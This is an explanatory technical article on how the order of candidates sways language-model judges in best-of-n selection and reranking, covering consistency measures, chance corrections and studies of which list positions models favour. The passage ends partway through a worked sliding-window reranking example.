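# Order and anchoring effects when a judge chooses among many candidates

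## What does it mean to choose the best of many candidates, and where does order come in?

An order effect is a change in a judge's verdict caused by the order in which the judge sees the candidates, when the candidates stay the same. The judge may be a person or a language model, and the candidates may be answers, solutions to a problem or documents. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Judging the Judges* that most research on language models as judges has looked at comparisons of two candidates. Many practical choices involve four, sixteen or a hundred.

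Suppose a user asks when a small regional museum opened, and a system generates four answers. One is polished and gives an exact but unsupported date. Another gives the right decade and adds that no source records the day. The other two are vague. A language model reads all four in one prompt and has to name the most reliable. It names the polished answer when that is listed first, but switches to the cautious one when that is moved to the top. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe similar cases in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, which uses factual questions with four candidate answers each. In those cases, the judge rewarded unsupported detail in a single fixed order, but the safer answer came out ahead over several shuffled orders.

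Other published cases show a model changing its choice when only the order changes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, rearranged the five options of one commonsense question, and GPT-4 changed its answer from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window". Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked a small model that reads both images and text to pick the best of three generated pictures of a Chilean family lunch. In all three orders, the model chose whichever picture came first. Human raters had scored the pictures 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1, so the order alone decided whether a user would get the worst or the best of them. This case is extreme even for this judge. It chose the first picture in 49% of its calls, compared with the 28% expected from an even spread, and it still tended to favour the image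 generator that people rated highest. A judge with twice as many parameters showed almost no position bias on the same task.

### Where judges choose from lists

Judges choose from lists in two main settings. One is best-of-n selection, in which a system generates n candidates for the same task and keeps the one the judge prefers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge returns the first, while a judge that cannot tell them apart picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average, so nearly all the benefit of generating four candidates depends on recognising the first. The natural measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's first choice is truly the best candidate.

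The other setting is reranking, in which a fast search system retrieves, say, a hundred documents and a slower, more careful judge reorders them to put the most relevant first. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, treat reranking and the comparison of answers as one problem, which is mostly right for order effects. But a mistake about the top candidate matters more in best-of-n selection, which discards all the others. In reranking, several documents can be relevant at once and a reader may look at the first ten, so an error at rank two does little harm.

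The winning candidate may be the only answer a user sees. Developers may also keep it as training data, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls rejection sampling. If the judge favors a certain position in the prompt, that preference adds noise to the next model's training data. A human overseer may receive the winner for approval, but someone who reads only one of sixteen proposed solutions cannot tell from it that another order would have produced a different one. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose an agent's next tool or route a customer's request, where other software acts on the choice without human review.

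Some existing systems have a judge compare many candidates at once without controlling for order. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for abstract visual puzzles in which a judge reads all the candidate solutions in one prompt. The candidates appear in the same order every time the judge runs, which the paper lists as a known limitation.

### Ways of putting the question

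A judge can evaluate candidates one at a time (pointwise), two at a time (pairwise) or as a whole list in one prompt (listwise). A single pass is one listwise call in which the judge sees every candidate and either picks a winner or ranks them. A tournament makes smaller comparisons and combines the results. It can eliminate the losers as it goes or compare every pair.

| Format | What the judge sees in one call | Sample prompt |
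|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One candidate | "Rate the accuracy of this answer from 1 to 10." |
| Pairwise | Two candidates | "Which answer is more accurate, A or B?" |
| Listwise, single pass | All n candidates | "Here are eight answers, A to H. Name the most accurate." |
| Tournament | Two or a few candidates, over many calls | "Which of these four answers should go through to the next round?" |

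Pointwise judging scores each candidate in a separate prompt. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) notes that presentation order therefore cannot affect the scores. But the scores are coarse. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, it used only about twenty different values, and two similar answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. Choosing the top score out of four found the best answer in 31.6% of cases, against 25% for a blind guess. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the same model directly which of two answers was better cut the ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its agreement with the reference labels. The gain did not carry over to every test with four candidates. Still, direct comparison brings out differences that separate scores miss, which explains why people keep putting candidates side by side even though their order can then affect the result.

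Malik and colleagues tested language models as judges in two formats, either picking the best of four answers or rating each answer alone. Neither format is always better, and they reported whichever worked better for each model.

### Position bias, anchoring and their look-alikes

A judge has position bias when a candidate's place in the prompt systematically affects its chance of winning. Primacy is an advantage for candidates that appear early, and recency is an advantage for those that appear late. Both terms come from psychology, where they belong to the serial position effect, people's tendency to give more weight to the beginning and end of a list than to its middle (*SCOPE*, 2025). In a comparison of two candidates, position bias reduces to slot bias, a preference for either the first or the second position.

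Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen score or candidate on a later judgement. A teacher who has just given an essay nine out of ten may mark the next one higher than she would have marked it on its own. Anchoring is easy to confuse with the effect of position, because reordering the candidates can change both a candidate's place and what comes before it. One way to separate the two is to keep a candidate in third place and swap the first two. If the third candidate's score changes, its own position can't be the cause. Anchoring can also affect pointwise judging when the judge scores candidates one after another in the same conversation and can still see the earlier scores.

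A change of winner after reordering may be due to chance, because language models often choose their words with some randomness and can return different verdicts on the same prompt. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore distinguish repetition consistency, which is agreement between repeated calls in the same order, from permutation consistency, which is agreement across orders as well. Huang, Huang and colleagues found that running their judge several times in one order brought no steady improvement, while running it as often in different orders did. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of order and randomness most clearly in *Consider, Then Choose*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer when they re-sent an identical request, but one shuffle of the options changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five benchmarks, so randomness between calls cannot explain the changes.

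When a judge's choices vary between calls, noise alone can explain only a limited rate of reversals after a swap. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) considers a judge that prefers one of two candidates on content and picks it with probability p in each call, whatever the order. Two calls then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q chooses different candidates before and after a swap with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50% and reaches 100% when q is 1. In that study, 55.4% of swaps changed the winner, more than noise alone allows. Two of the judges had reversal rates below 50%, which could have come from either noise or a mild position bias.

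By the same calculation, two noisy calls on a list of n candidates can disagree up to 1 − 1/n of the time, which is 75% for four candidates and 95% for twenty. A high rate of changed winners after reordering is therefore weaker evidence of an order effect in a list than in a pair, and a study of lists needs repeated calls in an unchanged order as a baseline.

Some biases follow a candidate whatever its position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that they chose the longer of two responses in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. Many of the judges also favoured responses from their own or a related model. The same judges had a slot bias, picking the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 4.2%. Shuffling can reveal slot bias and help cancel it, but it doesn't correct a bias towards length, so a judge can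 make the same choice in every order and still choose badly.

### What a list adds to a pair

Order now has little effect on some judges when they compare pairs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that, for judges that reason before they answer, swapping two answers changed the verdict in only 1.4–2.6% of cases on a hard benchmark, though one small model changed 38.6% of its verdicts on the same benchmark. A small effect in pairs doesn't guarantee a small effect in lists, because a candidate in a list of n can be in any of n positions, most of them neither first nor last. The favoured position need not be at either end. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), where models picked the funniest of ten cards, DeepSeek favoured position 3 and Grok favoured position 10. The terms primacy and recency describe a preference for position 3 poorly. Shi and colleagues extend them to lists by counting a preference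 for the first candidate as primacy and everything else as recency, so a preference for position 3 of ten would count as recency.

Listing many candidates together also gives the judge more text to read. *GenSelect* (2025), which has a model compare all the candidate solutions to a mathematics problem at once, ran into difficulty above sixteen candidates because its judge could handle only 40,960 tokens (word fragments) in total. Split among sixteen solutions, that is 2,560 tokens each, with none left for the judge's own output. Even when everything fits, the judge must compare a solution near the end with one it read thousands of words earlier.

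Measurements suggest that the effect grows with the number of options. Huang, Teng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model, match bank customers' messages to one of several intents. A single shuffle changed 4.7% of its answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty. Liu and colleagues found a much steeper rise for a commercial system, the OpenAI Decisions API. With four options, the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested was 97.8% of its average accuracy; with 151 options, it was 44.2%. Some of that fall comes from the test itself, which tried as many orders as there were options and so gave the system more chances to make a mistake on longer lists. The Qwen figures are the fairer comparison because they use one shuffle at every length. Both results come from models that choose without writing out any reasoning, so they don't show how fast the effect grows for a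 judge that reasons first.

There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order n candidates, because any of the n can go first, any of the remaining n − 1 can go second, and so on. This number grows very quickly with n. A pair has only two orders, so pairwise judging can cover them all. The standard remedy is to judge the pair in both orders and accept a candidate only if it wins both times.

| Candidates (n) | Possible orderings (n!) | Time to try them all, at one call per second | Calls to compare every pair in both orders |
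|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 seconds | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 seconds | 12 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 11 hours | 56 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 billion years | 380 |

Trying every order of four candidates takes 24 calls, which is expensive but feasible. With eight candidates, a single decision takes 40,320 calls, which is impractical. With twenty it is impossible, since even running calls in parallel at a million per second would take about 77,000 years.

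People instead try a few orders and hope that these represent the rest. For n candidates, Shi and colleagues use n orders in which each candidate takes each place exactly once. The simplest way to build such a set is rotation: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Rotation fully balances any bias that depends only on a candidate's own place. But B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so any effect A has on the candidate after it stays in the result. The rotations also depend on the starting order. For twenty candidates, they cover about one in 10¹⁷ of the possible orders, and Huang, Teng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still changed some of its answers when they averaged over all the rotations and then shuffled the starting order. Permutation self-consistency shuffles the candidates to get its orders and combines the resulting rankings. A tournament compares candidates in pairs, so each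 comparison can be run in both orders. The table's last column shows what this requires if every candidate is compared with every other.

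## How is order sensitivity measured when there are more than two candidates?

Swapping two candidates once tests both possible orders, but with a longer list, order can affect the result in more ways. The winner may change in one order out of eight, or the same candidate may win every time while the candidates below it change places. Some measures therefore cover only the winner and others cover the whole ranking, and a judge can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

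### Whether the same candidate wins

Shi and colleagues use three measures based on which candidate wins. One of them, repetition stability, tests for randomness in the judge's verdicts. The judge gets the same prompt several times, and the prompt's score is the share of calls that return the most common verdict. If three calls return A, A and B, the score is 2/3. The judge's repetition stability is the average score over all prompts.

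Shi and colleagues called the judge three times per prompt, and with so few calls even random verdicts score high. A judge that chose between two verdicts by coin toss would average 0.75, because all three verdicts would agree a quarter of the time (scoring 1) and otherwise split two to one (scoring 2/3). The most capable judges scored above 0.95 on pairs, but even a score of 0.96 means that about one prompt in eight got a verdict that differed from the other two.

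Position consistency is the share of lists for which the judge picks the same candidate in all n balanced orders. With the rotations ABC, BCA and CAB, candidate A wins every time only if the judge picks place 1, then place 3, then place 2. One different pick makes the list inconsistent, so a judge that picks A in two of the three orders scores the same on that list as one that picks a different winner each time.

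Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. Take N pairs, each judged in both orders. Let F be the number of pairs in which the judge picked the first slot both times, and S the number in which it picked the second slot both times. The published formula multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, subtracts one product from the other and rescales the result to run from −1 to +1. This is simpler than it looks, because the products cancel:

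S × S/(S + F) − F × F/(S + F) = S − F

Preference fairness is (S − F)/N, where N is the number of pairs, each judged in both orders, and F and S count the pairs in which the judge picks the first or second slot both times. If a judge picks the first slot both times in 15 pairs out of 100 and the second slot both times in 5, its score is −0.10. Negative scores mean primacy and positive scores mean recency. A score of zero can come from a judge that never changes its verdict or from one that favors each slot equally often.

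In lists of more than two candidates, every place but the first counts as recency, so a score of zero is no longer neutral. If a judge's inconsistent choices are spread evenly over a list of three, two-thirds of them count as recency, and the judge gets a positive score equal to a third of its inconsistency rate. In a list of ten, the neutral score would be 80% of that rate.

The list experiment used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as mathematics and writing. Shi and colleagues drew nine models at random, grouped them into three lists of three, and had four language models pick the best answer in all three orders.

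| Judge | Position consistency, pairs | Position consistency, lists of three | Preference fairness, pairs | Preference fairness, lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

Even the two most consistent judges changed their winner at least once in about a third of the lists. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in two thirds and had an error rate of 12%, while the other three had no errors. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are more useful for showing how the measures behave than for judging today's systems.

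The fairness column has to be read against the neutral value worked out above. The averages imply that the first place attracted roughly 24% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's inconsistent choices, 22% of GPT-4o's, 13% of Gemini-1.5-pro's and 54% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. An even spread would give 33%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score of −0.05 looks almost neutral, but its first-place share is about as far above 33% as Gemini-1.5-pro's is below it.

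### Why raw consistency rates mislead

The table seems to show that every judge gets worse on lists. Much of that drop would appear anyway. Suppose a judge picks a place at random in every call. Some candidate wins in the first order, and in each of the other n − 1 orders the same candidate has a 1/n chance of winning again. The judge is therefore consistent over all n orders with probability

(1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = n¹⁻ⁿ

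Consistency is the share of lists on which a judge picks the same candidate in every ordering. If a judge sees n candidates in n orderings and picks at random each time, its expected consistency is 1/n^(n-1), which is 1/2 for two candidates, 1/9 for three, 1/64 for four and one in a billion for ten. A consistency of 0.55 is barely better than chance on pairs but about five times chance on lists of three, so raw rates for lists of different lengths can't be compared.

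One common correction for chance is (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), which gives 0 for a random judge and 1 for a perfectly consistent one. On this scale, Claude-3.5-Sonnet scores about the same on pairs and lists (0.64 and 0.63), while GPT-4o rises from 0.52 on pairs to 0.64 on lists and Gemini-1.5-pro rises from 0.24 to 0.49. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo falls noticeably, from 0.40 to 0.26.

These results don't show that lists are easier than pairs, because the judges saw different candidates in each. The pairs always included an answer from one fixed model, while the lists mixed nine models. The list prompts also let the judge declare a tie. If a random judge chose a tie as often as any other option, and three declared ties counted as consistent, chance for three candidates would be 1/16 instead of 1/9. With a tie option in the pairs too, chance there would be 1/3, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's corrected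 score would fall from 0.73 for pairs to 0.65 for three candidates instead of staying level. Consistency can also fall below chance, since a judge that always picks the first position scores 0 at any list length.

Random picking is an extreme case, but the same problem affects good judges. Suppose a judge names its favourite in nine calls out of ten, whatever the order, and otherwise picks another candidate at random. It would be consistent on 82% of pairs, 73% of lists of three, 66% of lists of four and 35% of lists of ten. Its consistency falls even though order has no effect on it, because longer lists require more calls and each call is another chance to pick a different candidate. Shi and colleagues measured repetition stability only on pairs, so their results don't show how much of the inconsistency on lists was noise of this kind.

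Consistency also depends on how far apart the candidates are in quality. Shi and colleagues measure this with a win rate that credits a candidate with 1 for each list it wins in every order and 1/n for each tied or inconsistent list, where n is the number of candidates in a list. The quality gap is the distance between that rate and 1/n, the rate a candidate would get if every list ended in a tie. Judges became more consistent as the gap widened from zero, both on pairs and on lists of three. In a regression over two benchmarks, the quality gap explained more of the variation in consistency than any other factor except the identity of the judge, while answer length explained almost none.

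The measure itself produces part of that relation, because it counts an inconsistent list as a tie among all candidates, which moves every win rate towards 1/n. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, no candidate's win rate can fall below 30% or rise above 70%, so an inconsistent judge will always seem to be facing close candidates. The finding probably still holds. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, who measured the gap using the two answers' scores and also found fewer conflicts between orders when the gap was wide.

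This matters for best-of-n selection, where the candidates often come from one model and are close in quality. A benchmark that mixes answers from strong and weak models will probably understate how often order determines the winner in best-of-n selection.

### Comparing whole rankings

When the judge returns a full ranking, the usual starting point is the Kendall tau distance, the number of candidate pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. ABCD and BACD disagree only about A and B, so their distance is 1. A list of n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 6 the largest possible distance for four candidates. Kendall's tau correlation puts the distance d on a fixed scale:

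τ = 1 − 4d / (n(n − 1))

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. For example, ABCD and BACD agree on five of six pairs, so their τ is 0.67.

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, gives every pair of candidates equal weight. Swapping the bottom two candidates therefore lowers the correlation as much as swapping the top two, though only the swap at the top changes the winner. In a list of 25, two rankings with different winners can still have a correlation of 0.99, while reversing everything below first place gives a correlation of −0.84 without changing the winner.

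Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, base several measures on such pairs. The judge ranks the same n candidates presented in M different orders, and they compute four quantities from the rankings.

- Top-k exposure, Eₖ(p), is the probability that a candidate ends up among the top k when it stood at place p in the prompt. If places make no difference, it equals k/n everywhere, which is 20% for the top five of 25.
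- Pairwise preference instability shows whether the preference between two candidates depends on where they stand. Divide the prompt into regions such as head, middle and tail. Let q(i, j | a, b) be the share of orders in which i ranks above j when i stands in region a and j in region b. The instability of the pair is the largest of these values minus the smallest, max q − min q, over all combinations of regions that occur. The measure is the average over all pairs.
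- Global preference inconsistency shows how badly the best single ranking fits all the results. Let q(i, j) be the share of all M orders in which i ranks above j. A summary ranking σ that puts i above j contradicts a share 1 − q(i, j) of the results. Adding these shares over all pairs gives D(σ), and the measure is the smallest D(σ) divided by the number of pairs. Since nobody can search every ranking of a long list, Bito and colleagues sort the candidates by their wins and then swap pairs until no swap helps.
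- Listwise output consistency is the average Kendall correlation between the rankings from different orders.

Three hypothetical judges illustrate how the measures differ. One ranks the candidates in the order the prompt lists them, one gives a different ranking each time without favouring any position, and one always ranks them ABC.

| | Copying judge | Scrambling judge | Steady judge |
|---|---|---|---|
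| Ranking when the prompt lists ABC | ABC | ABC | ABC |
| Ranking when the prompt lists BCA | BCA | CAB | ABC |
| Ranking when the prompt lists CAB | CAB | BCA | ABC |
| Top-1 exposure of places 1, 2 and 3 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33% each | 33% each |
| Pairwise preference instability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Global preference inconsistency | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Listwise output consistency | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |

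The copying and scrambling judges produce the same three rankings, but in response to different prompts. In both cases, A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so no single ranking agrees with all three majorities. A best-fitting ranking, such as ABC, contradicts 1/3 of the results for A and B, 1/3 for B and C, and 2/3 for A and C, an average of 0.44 per pair. Exposure distinguishes the copying judge from the scrambling judge, but not the scrambling judge from the steady one. This is because the scrambling judge favours no position, although the order alone decides which candidate it ranks first.

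Bito and colleagues had three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) rerank films and books for users with known histories. A faster system supplied lists of 15, 25 or 50 items, each with at least one item that the user later chose. They presented each list in 20 different orders. The rankings came from the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates' labels, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking and randomness in generation could not affect the comparison.

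They compared a single pass with three remedies. One averages three shuffled passes, and another selects the top candidate, removes it and reshuffles the rest. The third, an adapted version of a method called STELLA, is a calibration. It uses up to 150 probe lists to learn how the place of a relevant candidate affects the place that the model picks. For each new list it then makes up to ten calls in different orders, and after each call it updates its estimate of which candidate is best. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films, where the hit rate is the share of lists with a relevant film in the top five:

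| Method | Hit rate | Pairwise preference instability | Global preference inconsistency | Listwise output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 55.6% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Average of three passes | 54.8% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Adapted STELLA | 59.2% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Select, remove, reshuffle | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

STELLA had the best hit rate and flattened the exposure curve, where the single pass had favoured films late in the prompt. But two STELLA rankings of the same list agreed on only 56% of pairs, hardly more than unrelated rankings would, while two single passes agreed on 82%. On lists of 25, STELLA had the best hit rate and the worst consistency for all three models on both datasets. These results show that flat exposure can hide unstable rankings, but only for one model and one dataset, because the exposure curves cover only Llama-3.2-3B on films.

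It is less clear how much this matters for choosing a single winner. STELLA learns from the top-ranked candidate in each call, which may leave the lower ranks close to arbitrary, and Kendall correlation gives those ranks full weight. Bito and colleagues don't report how often the top candidate changed. All three remedies also shuffle the list internally, so some of the remaining variation could come from those shuffles rather than from the input order. Rerunning each method on an unchanged list with fresh shuffles would show how much variation the shuffles cause.

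The instability figures are best used to compare methods. A pair of candidates can fall into nine combinations of the three regions, so 20 orders give about two observations for each combination. One odd ranking out of 20 can therefore raise a pair's instability to 0.5 or even 1.

### What a careful audit reports

As a control, an audit needs to call the judge repeatedly with the candidates in the same order, and some judges give the same verdicts each time. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which tested four small open models on 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts for any model, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 per model.

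Commercial systems can be less consistent between runs. Ayyagari (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026) ran four judges through Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Two runs on identical input disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The disagreements were concentrated in close cases. On comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge.

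Subtracting the fixed-order control can change which model looks more sensitive to order. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested models that answer questions about text and images. They asked each question six times in different orders and, for a subset, six times in one order. On medical questions with several images, Gemini-Flash 3 changed its answer on 14% of questions across orders and Gemini-Pro 3.1 on 10%. With the order held fixed, the rates were 10% and 3%. Order might therefore explain 4 points for Flash and 7 for Pro, which reverses the raw ranking. With about 200 questions, a 3-point gap is only about six questions, and Paruchuri and colleagues treat the subtraction as only an estimate.

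The control must also use the same number of calls as the test. Paruchuri and colleagues count a question as changed if any of the six answers differs, so adding calls can only raise the count. A judge that randomly departs from its usual answer in 5% of calls would show a change on about 10% of lists after two calls, 26% after six and 64% after twenty. Position consistency has the same problem because longer lists require more orders.

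The orders should be balanced. Plain rotation keeps the same neighbours together. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) adds the reversed rotations, so that A comes directly before B as often as directly after it. The paper reorders the possible scores in a marking scheme, but the design also works for candidates. However, rotating ABCD and its reverse never puts A next to C. A better set has four orders instead of eight: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each candidate takes each place once and directly follows each of the others once. A set of n orders with this property exists for every even n.

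With balanced orders, an audit can test whether the judge favours any place. Xu and colleagues compare the number of times the judge picks each place with an even spread, using the chi-square statistic χ². Since χ² grows with the number of choices N, they convert it to Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1)))

V runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when every choice falls on one place, so it allows comparisons between lists of different lengths. A low V does not guarantee a stable winner. GPT-OSS-120B had a V of only 0.02 on five-point marking schemes, yet the answer it rated highest out of four changed on 21% to 38% of prompts when Xu and colleagues replaced a fixed order of the scores with balanced orders. Some of these changes may come from ties, since the model tends to return the same whole-number score on every call when the order is fixed and the temperature is zero.

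For best-of-n selection, the most useful measure is how often the winner changes between orders. A good way to compute this rate is to take every pair of orders for a list and count the share in which the judge picks different winners. If the judge picks A, A, A and B across four orders, three of the six pairs differ and the rate is 50%, whereas position consistency would count the list only as a failure. Adding more orders makes the rate more precise without pushing it up, and a judge that picks at random has a rate of 1 − 1/n. The same calculation on repeated calls in one order gives a control rate to subtract from this one. Testing 200 lists of eight candidates with eight orders and eight repeats of one order takes 3,200 calls.

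Studies should also report failed calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* keeps a pair only if both orders produce a readable verdict, which left 1,831 of 2,400 MT-Bench pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. The loss is greater for longer lists, because all n orders must produce a readable verdict. If 5% of calls fail independently, only 66% of lists of eight have a complete set of verdicts. Comparing pairs of orders keeps the usable verdicts from the remaining third, though the lists with failed calls may also be the hardest to judge.

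## Which positions do language models favour in a long list?

For some years the usual answer was that language models favour both ends of the list. The idea comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages and varied the position of the only passage that contained the answer. The models answered best when that passage was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst score was below the 56.1% it reached with no passages.

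The models in this test only had to find a fact, not weigh the passages against each other, so the result may not explain position bias in judges, although people often cite it for that. A model that overlooks the middle of a long text will probably misjudge candidates there, but a model that reads everything perfectly can still prefer whichever candidate comes first. The U-shaped pattern does not always hold for finding facts either. *HELMET* (2024), a test of models on long inputs, placed a fact at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly did best when the fact was near the end, and often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. A few, including Llama-3, still tended to favour the start.

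### Counting reversed pairs

In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank twenty randomly ordered passages by relevance to a search query. For every pair of places in the prompt, such as the 3rd and the 17th, they counted how often the model ranked the later passage above the earlier one. They call this a reversal. Twenty places give 190 pairs. Because the order is random, for any pair of places the later passage deserves the higher rank half the time. A judge without position bias would therefore reverse all 190 pairs at about the same rate, so any pattern among them must come from position.

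GPT-3.5 reversed pairs in the middle of the list more often than pairs near either end, and it seemed to handle passages after the fifteenth poorly. GPT-4 reversed pairs late in the list more often than pairs at the start.

The charts compare each pair's reversal rate with the model's average on the dataset, not with the 50% that an unbiased judge would reach, so they don't show that a frequently reversed pair is a mistake. GPT-3.5 reversed too few pairs overall, which means that it kept too much of the input order. If its rate were 40% on average, 48% in the middle and 35% at the ends, the middle would appear heavily reversed on the chart, although the model would be almost unbiased there and more biased towards the input order at the ends. The analysis shows that order affects the two models in different parts of the list, but it doesn't show which candidates gain.

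The evidence for this pattern also comes only from reranking, so the pattern may not hold for whole answers. A reader can often tell quickly whether a hundred-word passage is about the right subject, but judging a solution or an essay requires reading it to the end.

### Moving one good candidate through the list

Several newer studies use the simpler design of *Lost in the Middle* but have models rank or choose items. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the top 20 passages for each query and put the relevant one in each position from 1 to 20. The models they tested, which other researchers had fine-tuned for reranking, did worse when the relevant passage came later in the list, so they favoured the front.

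Résumés are closer to whole answers, since each is long and has several strengths and weaknesses to weigh. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, gave models a job posting and 15 résumés averaging about 1,200 tokens each. Recruiters had approved one of the résumés for the job, and the other 14 were drawn at random. ChatGLM3-6B, a small model without extra training, did well when the right résumé was listed first. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the résumé moved back and recovered only slightly in the last position. In the main test, it ranked the right résumé first on 7.9% of lists, barely above the 6.7% expected by chance, so its success when that résumé was listed first had almost nothing to do with the content. GLM-4-Plus, a commercial model with more than 100 billion parameters, ranked the right résumé first on 68% of lists, but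 it still showed the familiar U-shaped pattern, doing better when that résumé was near either end of the list than in the middle.

The most recent models in these tests instead favour later positions. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B compare four résumés in all 24 orders for each of 14 jobs. The résumés for each job were versions of one original, edited to list different qualifications so that one was the strongest. The models chose the strongest résumé more often than any other, but less often the closer it was to the top of the list. They also favoured the second résumé when comparing only two.

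Both studies use résumés, but one finds a U-shaped pattern or a preference for the front of the list, while the other finds a preference for the end. They use different models and list lengths. They also use different kinds of candidates. One uses near-copies of a single résumé, which force the judge to compare details, while the other draws résumés at random, mostly from people in the wrong field. Neither study varies these factors separately, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

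The position a model favours may depend on how good the candidates are. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to pick the strongest résumé, or the best wall colour for a child's room, from sets of two or three presented in every order. Each set contained candidates of similar quality, at one of four quality levels. When all the candidates were good, the models favoured the first. When the candidates were weaker, the models generally favoured later ones, although Claude 3 Haiku's choices among three colours did not follow this pattern.

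When models chose among three weaker candidates, the later position they favoured was often the middle one. GPT-4o-mini picked the middle colour every time in the second-worst set when the temperature was zero, and Claude 3 Haiku picked it in 83% of calls in the worst set. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the middle résumé at three of the four quality levels. But in one set of colours, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle and chose the first and last equally often.

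These percentages exaggerate how much order matters in an ordinary list. Yin and colleagues kept only sets of three in which every candidate won in at least one of the six orders, so order decided the winner in every set. The study can therefore show which positions a judge favours, but not how often order changes the result. If judges of whole answers behave the same way, correcting for a first-place preference measured on easy questions, where most answers are good, could make the judge worse on hard questions, where most answers are bad.

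Some researchers find hardly any effect. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten options, each representing a cultural region such as Nordic Europe. Cramér's V, the measure of uneven choice from the previous section, stayed below 0.09 for every region, which the paper calls negligible. But in a list of ten, V can be small even when one place has a clear advantage. When the models chose the Eastern European option, it stood first 15.5% of the time, against 10% for a judge without position bias. If the other nine places share the remainder equally, this advantage gives a V of only 0.06. The result also pools all 17 models, so a preference for the front in some could cancel a preference for the back in others.

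### The order that reranking adds

In reranking, the judge's own preference is only part of the order effect. A search system has already sorted the documents, which puts most of the good ones near the front. There may also be too many documents for one prompt. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) therefore proposed a sliding window that starts at the back of the list. The judge ranks the last w documents, then the window moves s places towards the front and the judge ranks the documents now inside it. These steps repeat until the window reaches the front.

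In this example, a search system returns eight documents in the order A to H, and a judge ranks them using a window of four and a step of two. H is the best document and G the second best, but in the first call the judge wrongly ranks E above G.

| Call | Places read | Order in the prompt | Judge's ranking | Whole list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 8 | E, F, G, H | H, E, G, F | A, B, C, D, H, E, G, F |
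| 2 | 3 to 6 | C, D, H, E | H, C, D, E | A, B, H, C, D, E, G, F |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | A, B, H, C | H, A, B, C | H, A, B, C, D, E, G, F |

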